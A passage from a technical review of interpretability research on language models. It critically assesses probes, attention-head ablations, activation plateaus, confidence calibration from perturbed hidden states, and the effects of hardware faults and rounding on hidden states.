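A probe trained to predict whether the model answers correctly is slightly better at predicting sensitivity than the probe trained on sensitivity itself. The sensitivity probe may therefore mostly detect difficult problems. After the researchers removed the part of the sensitivity probe's score that the correctness probe explained, its AUROC was still 0.738. This suggests that it also detects something else, but the correctness probe is only a noisy measure of difficulty, so the adjustment probably removes too little.

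### How the researchers chose the layer

Layer 18 had the highest test score of Qwen's 28 layers, and the researchers acknowledge that their interval doesn't account for this selection. If all 28 layers were equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would exceed the true value by about 0.08 on average. Neighbouring layers contain similar information, so the bias is probably much smaller, but even a small bias matters when the lead over entropy is only 0.033. In a separate run that varied the sensitivity threshold, the probe's AUROC at 0.5 nats was 0.731, almost the same as entropy's.

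Nested cross-validation avoids this bias by choosing the layer within the training data and using the test data only once. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used it for a probe that predicts, before Qwen3-4B writes any code, whether the code will pass its tests. Over 50 random splits of 444 tasks, the average AUROC was 0.881, or 0.842 after removing the linear effect of prompt length. Neighbouring layers performed almost equally well, so the choice of layer mattered little. The same may be true of DECOY, but checking this would require nested cross-validation there too.

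### New families and familiar templates

The researchers built 15 more families after training and tested a fixed layer-16 probe on them. Its AUROC was 0.820 overall, but only 0.667 on the five type B families and 0.688 on the ten type C families. The overall figure is higher because eight of the ten type C families were sensitive, compared with two of the five type B families, and the probe gave type C families higher scores. A rule that only ranked type C families above type B families would have an AUROC of 0.70. Within types, the probe ordered 15 of 22 sensitive–stable pairs correctly, which is too few to distinguish from guessing.

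Cue type matters less in the main test, where most families are type B. A probe trained and tested on type B alone scored 0.728. But probes didn't transfer between types. One trained on type A scored 0.451 on type B, and one trained on type B scored 0.511 on type A. The hidden states therefore don't seem to contain one general signal of distraction that a linear probe can find.

The probe may instead detect the kind of problem. In 71% of cases, a held-out family belonged to the same cluster of similar templates as some training families. The probe's most confident mistakes were on problems that resembled sensitive ones but had no number close to the answer. Holding out whole clusters would test this explanation.

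When the researchers held out whole areas of physics, such as mechanics, the AUROC was 0.750. But they also report an average of 0.734 with shuffled labels, which should give about 0.5. If that figure is right, it casts doubt on the other results too. The 0.734 may be a reporting error, because a list of results elsewhere in the paper gives 0.7343 as the score of the domain-generalisation probe.

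### The spread between versions

The main probe doesn't measure activation distance, because averaging the four states discards the distances between them. For example, states at 1 and −1 have the same average as states at 10 and −10.

A second probe uses the spread of the states across the four versions. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a larger model trained to reason, it predicted the model's own sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.703 (interval 0.602 to 0.797). If the spread consists of one variance for each entry of the hidden state, the variances add up to the average squared distance of the four states from their mean. But the probe weights each variance separately, and the researchers don't report how well the unweighted sum predicts sensitivity. This probe is the closest DECOY comes to testing activation distance, but it is still a trained classifier.

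The DeepSeek probe also lacks the main probe's controls. There is no TF-IDF score for DeepSeek's labels, and layer 44 was the best of the model's 64 layers. Qwen's hidden states apparently predicted DeepSeek's labels at 0.725, slightly better than DeepSeek's own spread did. Much of the signal may therefore come from the problems rather than from how DeepSeek processes them.

For Llama, the spread probe did best at layer 0, with an AUROC of 0.702. The researchers describe layer 0 as the token embeddings before any processing and attribute the result to the words of the prompt. But the versions of a family in their examples end in the same words, so their last-token embeddings should be identical and their spread zero. Perhaps "layer 0" refers to the state after the first layer.

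### What the near tie with entropy means

To compare the main probe with entropy, the researchers repeatedly drew 135 families at random, with replacement, and scored both predictors on each draw. The probe's advantage was 0.033, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141. They describe the two as on par, but the interval includes a substantial advantage for either. They would need roughly 1,400 families for a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.033.

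Results on other measures were also mixed. The probe's predicted probabilities had a slightly lower mean squared error than those based on entropy (0.204 against 0.214; always predicting the average would give 0.250). But at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of stable families, entropy caught 25 of the 70 sensitive families and the probe caught 20.

Adding hidden states to the combined baseline raised its AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, a gain whose interval just includes zero. That baseline is weak, since entropy alone scores higher. The gain over entropy is 0.045, reported without an interval. The baseline's features also include the log-probability of the correct answer, which nobody would have for a new question.

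Entropy should predict DECOY's label well because the label is itself a change in output probability. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, a model's uncertainty about a question predicted how much irrelevant text would change its accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.21 when the two were measured on separate samples) but not whether accuracy would rise or fall. DECOY's label counts only falls in log-probability, but it uses the largest of three, so a family whose log-probabilities vary widely will usually count as sensitive. The label therefore mostly reflects the size of the changes, which uncertainty predicts.

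Someone who can see token probabilities has little reason yet to seek access to hidden states for this kind of instability. There is more reason to do so for errors that a model makes confidently, such as Cheang and colleagues' associated errors, where token probability did no better than guessing.

### Removing attention heads

The researchers also looked for the components that cause the drop in confidence. Each layer divides its attention among several heads that work in parallel. On 20 strongly sensitive type B families, they disabled four of Qwen's heads at layer 16 and measured S again. They report the reduction in S as a share of its original value, so 1 means the drop has disappeared.

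| Intervention | Average reduction |
|---|---|
| Disable four heads at layer 16 | 1.870 |
| Disable head 11 alone | 1.848 |
| Insert activations from a stable family | 0.590 |
| Insert activations from a family with the same answer | 0.405 |
| Disable heads at layer 10 | 0.374 |
| Random changes of equal size | 0.021 |
| Insert activations from an unrelated family | −0.037 |

Disabling the heads hardly changed accuracy on 40 other families (70.0% before and 71.3% after), so it did not simply damage the model. The controls are good evidence that head 11 affects how Qwen's confidence responds to the cue.

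But the researchers' claim that this cancels the sensitivity is too strong. A reduction of 1.87 turns a drop of 2 nats into a rise of 1.74 nats, so the model's confidence still depends on the irrelevant detail, almost as strongly as before but in the opposite direction. Capping each family's reduction at 1 gives an average of 0.969, which looks like near-perfect removal only because the cap hides the reversal. The gap between the highest and lowest log-probability in each family would be a better measure.

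The researchers call the mechanism one layer wide because disabling head 11 had much less effect in layer 15 (0.540) and none in layer 17. But heads with the same number in different layers are separate components, so this comparison doesn't show how many other heads contribute.

The effect also appeared in five type A families that the researchers hadn't used to select the heads, but in only one of five type C families. They found no reliable effect in Llama or DeepSeek. Adding the probe's direction to the hidden states of 30 stable Qwen families made only 11 sensitive, even at twice the probe's own scale. The direction that best predicts sensitivity is therefore at most a small part of its cause.

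Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, found a much less localised mechanism in Llama-3.3-70B. They studied mathematics problems that the model got wrong after they added an irrelevant clause. Doubling the output of 134 attention heads that push against using the clause corrected 51% of the answers, compared with 19% for a similar number of random heads from other layers. The model also needs these heads for problems it normally solves. Disabling them cut accuracy on those problems from 100% to 47%, whereas disabling random heads cut it only to 98%.

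## Experiments that change the hidden state directly

Researchers can change a model's hidden states without changing the prompt by disabling an attention head, or by copying in a state from an English question or another wording. A change in the output then can't come from a change in the input, and the size of a text edit can't create a false link between state differences and errors. Researchers can also choose how far and in which direction to move a state, which they can't do by rewording a prompt.

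The drawback is that the edited state may be one that no real prompt produces. If two hidden states of length 10 have a cosine similarity of 0.2, roughly the average for different prompts in the Llama and Mistral models described earlier, the point halfway between them has a length of only 7.7. The later layers rarely received such vectors during training, so they may respond differently than they would to a natural state the same distance from the original.

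Models can detect some edits to their activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers disturbed a model's activations for one sentence by adding random noise or setting some of them to zero (dropout), and then questioned the model. To check that the disturbance didn't make models answer yes regardless of the question, they also asked questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether an English sentence was in French. No model answered yes to these more than 17.1% of the time.

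### Moving from one state to another

After "The house at the end of the street was very", the most probable next word for Qwen2-0.5B is "quiet". If the last word is "in" instead of "very", it is "a". Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, recorded the last-token state after the first layer for both prompts. Call these states A and B. They then ran the model on the first prompt, but replaced its state at that point with

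A + α(B − A)

for 50 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = 1 the state is B. For each value, they measured the Euclidean distance between the model's final hidden state and the one from the unedited run, then divided it by its value at α = 1.

For this pair and two similar ones, the output barely changed at first, changed sharply over a short stretch of the path, and then barely changed for the rest of it. The difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve, so the jump reflects a change in what the model would write. Janiak and colleagues call the areas where the output barely changes "stable regions", and others call them "activation plateaus".

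The output changed at a nearly constant rate for pairs such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Janiak and colleagues infer that both states in each pair lie in one region. The curves alone don't establish this, because dividing each distance by its value at α = 1 makes every curve end at 1, however small the total change in output. If the two states share a region, that total change should be small, which only the undivided distances could confirm.

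The prompts in all six pairs differ only in their last word, so the number of edited words can't explain why some curves jump and others don't. Because the earlier words are identical, the run at α = 1 is the same as an ordinary run on the second prompt. Both ends of the path are therefore states the model produces from ordinary prompts, though the points between them may not be.

Janiak and colleagues ran a larger test on five Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The jumps were steeper in larger models. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines, and the jumps sharpened during training. This sharpening levelled off earlier in OLMo-1B than in OLMo-7B. The plateaus therefore seem to come from training rather than architecture. However, the end of the path is less natural in this test because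 it combines the last state of one passage with the earlier states of another.

Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, though not in Gemma. Researchers later found plateaus in GPT-2 Large when they moved the hidden state along a curved path, which avoids the shorter vectors in the middle of a straight one. The plateaus were flatter when more layers separated the edit from the measurement. Holding the MLP outputs constant removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect.

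One explanation is that each layer slightly shrinks differences within a region and stretches those across a boundary. If each of 30 layers shrank a difference by 10%, about 4% of it would remain, whereas a 10% stretch at each layer would multiply it by about 17. This explanation fits the results for GPT-2 Large, but it doesn't explain why Gemma is different.

### What plateaus imply for activation distance

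Plateaus should make it common for a long move to change nothing and a short one to flip the answer, as in the two-dimensional example. Activation distance therefore predicts the output poorly within a region, but it may predict it well across a varied set of pairs, because states that are farther apart are more likely to have a boundary between them.

As a rough illustration of the size of this effect, suppose that hidden states lie along a line with a boundary every 10 units, and that each pair starts at a random point. A pair separated by a distance D of up to 10 then crosses a boundary with probability D/10. If the distances are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the AUROC of distance for predicting a crossing is 0.83. If they are spread evenly from 2 to 4, as they might be for rewordings of similar size, it falls to 0.58. If every pair has the same distance, whether a pair crosses depends only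 on its starting point, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Liu and Chu's bound may not help much either, because the gradient is small on a plateau.

The contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions, even for very similar prompts. If so, larger models may have more boundaries between close rewordings. Answers wouldn't necessarily change more often, since crossing a boundary may change only how the model phrases its reply.

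### Predicting errors from stability

If a model's confidence depends on how far its state is from a boundary, researchers could estimate the chance of an error by measuring how easily the output changes when they move the state. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, do this for each token of an answer. They take the hidden state after the last layer and find the direction in which the token's probability falls fastest. They move the state 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 units in that direction and recalculate the output each time. A small classifier then predicts whether the answer is correct from 75 features, such as the original entropy and the distance at which another token becomes the most likely.

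The table compares the AUROC of this method, CCPS, with that of the better of two trained baselines. LitCab learns an adjustment to the logits, and Calibration-Tuning fine-tunes the model to judge its own answers.

| Model | Method | MMLU, multiple choice | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | MMLU, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | CCPS | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| | Best rival | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
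| Qwen2.5 14B | CCPS | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| | Best rival | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Small 24B | CCPS | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| | Best rival | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | CCPS | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| | Best rival | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

CCPS does clearly better on most of the multiple-choice tests, but it does worse than Calibration-Tuning on open-ended questions for two of the four models. Its probabilities are fairly accurate, differing from the actual rates of correct answers by 4 to 9 percentage points on average.

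These results provide little evidence about the stability of the model's processing, because no layers follow the edited state. Only the output step remains, so the push changes each token's logit by the dot product of the push and that token's vector. The direction of the push is also calculated from the output. It is the probability-weighted average of the token vectors minus the chosen token's vector, then scaled to length one. Anyone with the token vectors and the full list of token probabilities could calculate the new probabilities without seeing a hidden state.

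CCPS may still be a good way to use output probabilities. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that the original entropy is among the most important features, along with several measured after the push. They don't compare CCPS with a classifier trained on only the original entropy and logit gaps, which would show what the push adds. They also suggest moving the state at earlier layers, so that later layers could absorb or amplify the change.

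Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, use disturbances to train a probe. The probe reads states from three layers, and its training penalises it if its confidence doesn't fall as the disturbance grows. The disturbances include swapped words and random noise in the hidden states. On TriviaQA, the probe scored 2 to 8 points higher than a standard probe in each of four language models. On MMLU, it gained less than one point. (The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, in percent. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on how common the positive cases are.)

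The disturbances seem to contribute little of this gain. When Luan and colleagues left the disturbed examples out of training, the TriviaQA score fell by 0.7 and 4.1 points for the two Llama models and rose slightly for Qwen 3 and Falcon. In the text, they describe drops of 2 to 4 points, which doesn't match these figures. Using one layer instead of three lowered the score by about 2 to 6 points in every model, so reading more layers probably accounts for much of the improvement.

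Luan and colleagues also report that the probe's confidence falls smoothly as the disturbance grows, and they conclude that the probe captures stability. But they trained the probe to behave this way and gave it the size of the disturbance as an input, so the smooth fall is not evidence about the language model.

Both methods assume that wrong answers are less stable than right ones, but persistent errors can be just as stable. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, try to detect these by measuring a gradient instead of a change in output. They add random noise to the vectors of the question's tokens and calculate how the weights of the last layer would have to change to make the name in the answer more probable. If g is this gradient without noise and g′ the gradient with noise, the score is

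S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))

They tested the score on questions for which the model's five sampled answers had largely the same meaning. Across two Llama models and three datasets, the score's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. The advantage was largest on SQuAD. On Natural Questions with Llama 3, the best output-side method nearly matched the score (0.761 against 0.766).

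To explain the result, Liew and colleagues argue that well-supported facts survive small changes to the weights, while memorised errors occupy a narrow minimum where the training loss rises steeply. Direct calculations offer some support, since the curvature of the loss averaged 2.5 times as high for the persistent errors as for facts.

A simpler explanation is that the score partly measures the probability of the name. The first factor, ‖g‖, involves no noise and tends to be larger when the model gives the name a lower probability. Curvature also tends to rise as that probability falls from 1 towards 0.5. Facts and errors can differ in probability even when all five samples agree, because an answer with a probability of 0.8 appears in all five about a third of the time. Comparing facts and errors with equal probabilities would test this explanation.

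The derivation also fits the score poorly. It assumes the gradient is zero without noise, in which case S would always be zero. Liew and colleagues' AUROCs for Llama 2 on SQuAD range from 0.69 to 0.80, although they say that changing the noise level a thousandfold alters performance by less than 2%.

### Mapping the states under one prompt onto those under another

The distance between the hidden states for two prompts combines a shift that every input shares with changes specific to each input. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) separate these two parts. They tested three language models and three models that also read images, giving each model the same texts or images under two instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?". The two instructions have different correct answers, so these are not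 paired inputs, but the method would also work for rewordings.

They fitted five kinds of map from the states under the first instruction to those under the second:

- a shift, which adds the same vector to every state
- a rotation or reflection with one scaling factor, plus a shift
- the same with a separate scaling factor for each axis
- any linear transformation plus a shift (an affine map)
- a small neural network

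They then ran the model under the first instruction on items they hadn't used for fitting, replaced the last-token state at one layer with its mapped version, and let the model answer.

A shift leaves the distances between items unchanged, and a rotation with one scaling factor leaves the ranking of those distances unchanged, so neither can make the states of joyful stories cluster together if they didn't before. Yet a shift alone substantially changed the models' behaviour, and adding the rotation improved it further. The affine map was the first to nearly restore the geometry found under the second instruction, and it brought the behaviour even closer to what that instruction produces.

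In one example, LLaVA-OneVision was given photographs and asked for the capital of France, and the researchers mapped its hidden state towards the one for "How many people are in this image?". With a shift, the model answered "two" instead of "Paris", even though the photographs showed different numbers of people. With the rotation, it gave the same count as the counting question's own state for five of seven photographs. The ranking of distances between the photographs was the same in both cases, so this improvement didn't require restoring the geometry.

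Matching the distances between items may not cause the remaining improvement either, because the more flexible maps generally also bring each state closer to its actual value under the second instruction. To separate the two effects, researchers could apply one random rotation to all the states from the second instruction. This would keep every distance between items correct but give the later layers vectors pointing in unfamiliar directions, so the model's behaviour would probably collapse.

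The shift accounted for the largest share of the change in hidden states. If the same is true of rewordings, much of the distance between two of Liu and Chu's templates may be the same for every question, and that shared part can't show which questions' answers change. Subtracting the average difference between the two templates before measuring distances would remove the shared part.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also fitted maps to rewordings of the second instruction. In Llama 3 8B, these maps predicted the states under the original wording almost as well as maps fitted to that wording, except in the earliest layers. The rewordings therefore moved the states in nearly the same way as the original wording did, at least on average over many texts.

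### Hardware faults and rounding

Hidden states can also change because of a fault in the computer that runs the model. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) flipped single bits in stored parameters. To measure how far the effect spread through the network, they calculated the share of activations that changed by more than 10% on the same input. They compared this share with the loss of accuracy in four image and audio networks, and with the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, in four language models.

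The models store most of their parameters at low precision and a few at high precision. In ResNet18, an image classifier, the typical flip in a high-precision parameter changed 54% of activations and reduced accuracy by 75 points. The typical flip in a low-precision parameter changed 1% of activations and did not reduce accuracy. High-precision flips that changed more activations tended to reduce accuracy more in every network except DS-CNN, an audio model in which nearly all such flips were so destructive that there was little variation to predict. The few harmful low-precision flips were not reliably the ones that changed the most activations.

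The input is fixed here, but the severity of the fault can confound the result just as edit size can. Flipping one bit of a 32-bit integer changes it by anything from 1 to about two billion, depending on the bit. A larger change will tend to affect more activations and do more damage, which could produce much of the correlation. The measure also ignores direction and treats an 11% change the same as a 1,000% change. This may be why it misses harmful low-precision flips, which could cause harm through a few important activations.

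Tiny differences arise even without a fault, because computers round numbers. For example, bfloat16, a format that many language models use, can represent only the even numbers between 256 and 512. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds to 256, so adding 1 twice still gives 256, but adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. Hardware may add numbers in a different order depending on, for example, how many prompts it is processing at once. Two runs of an identical prompt can therefore produce slightly different hidden states, even if the model always picks its most probable token.

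Such differences matter only when two tokens are almost tied. But one changed token can change the rest of a long answer, because the model builds every later token on it. The two runs are then processing different texts, which is partly why the distance between their hidden states grows. This is the same input-similarity artefact, except that the model generated the changed input itself.

To avoid this problem, researchers would have to compare the states just before the first token that differs and test whether their distance predicts the switch better than the gap between the top two logits, which is likely to be hard to beat. Repeated runs would also provide a baseline for studies of rewording. If two wordings produce states no farther apart than two runs of the same prompt do, the distance between them may be due only to rounding.
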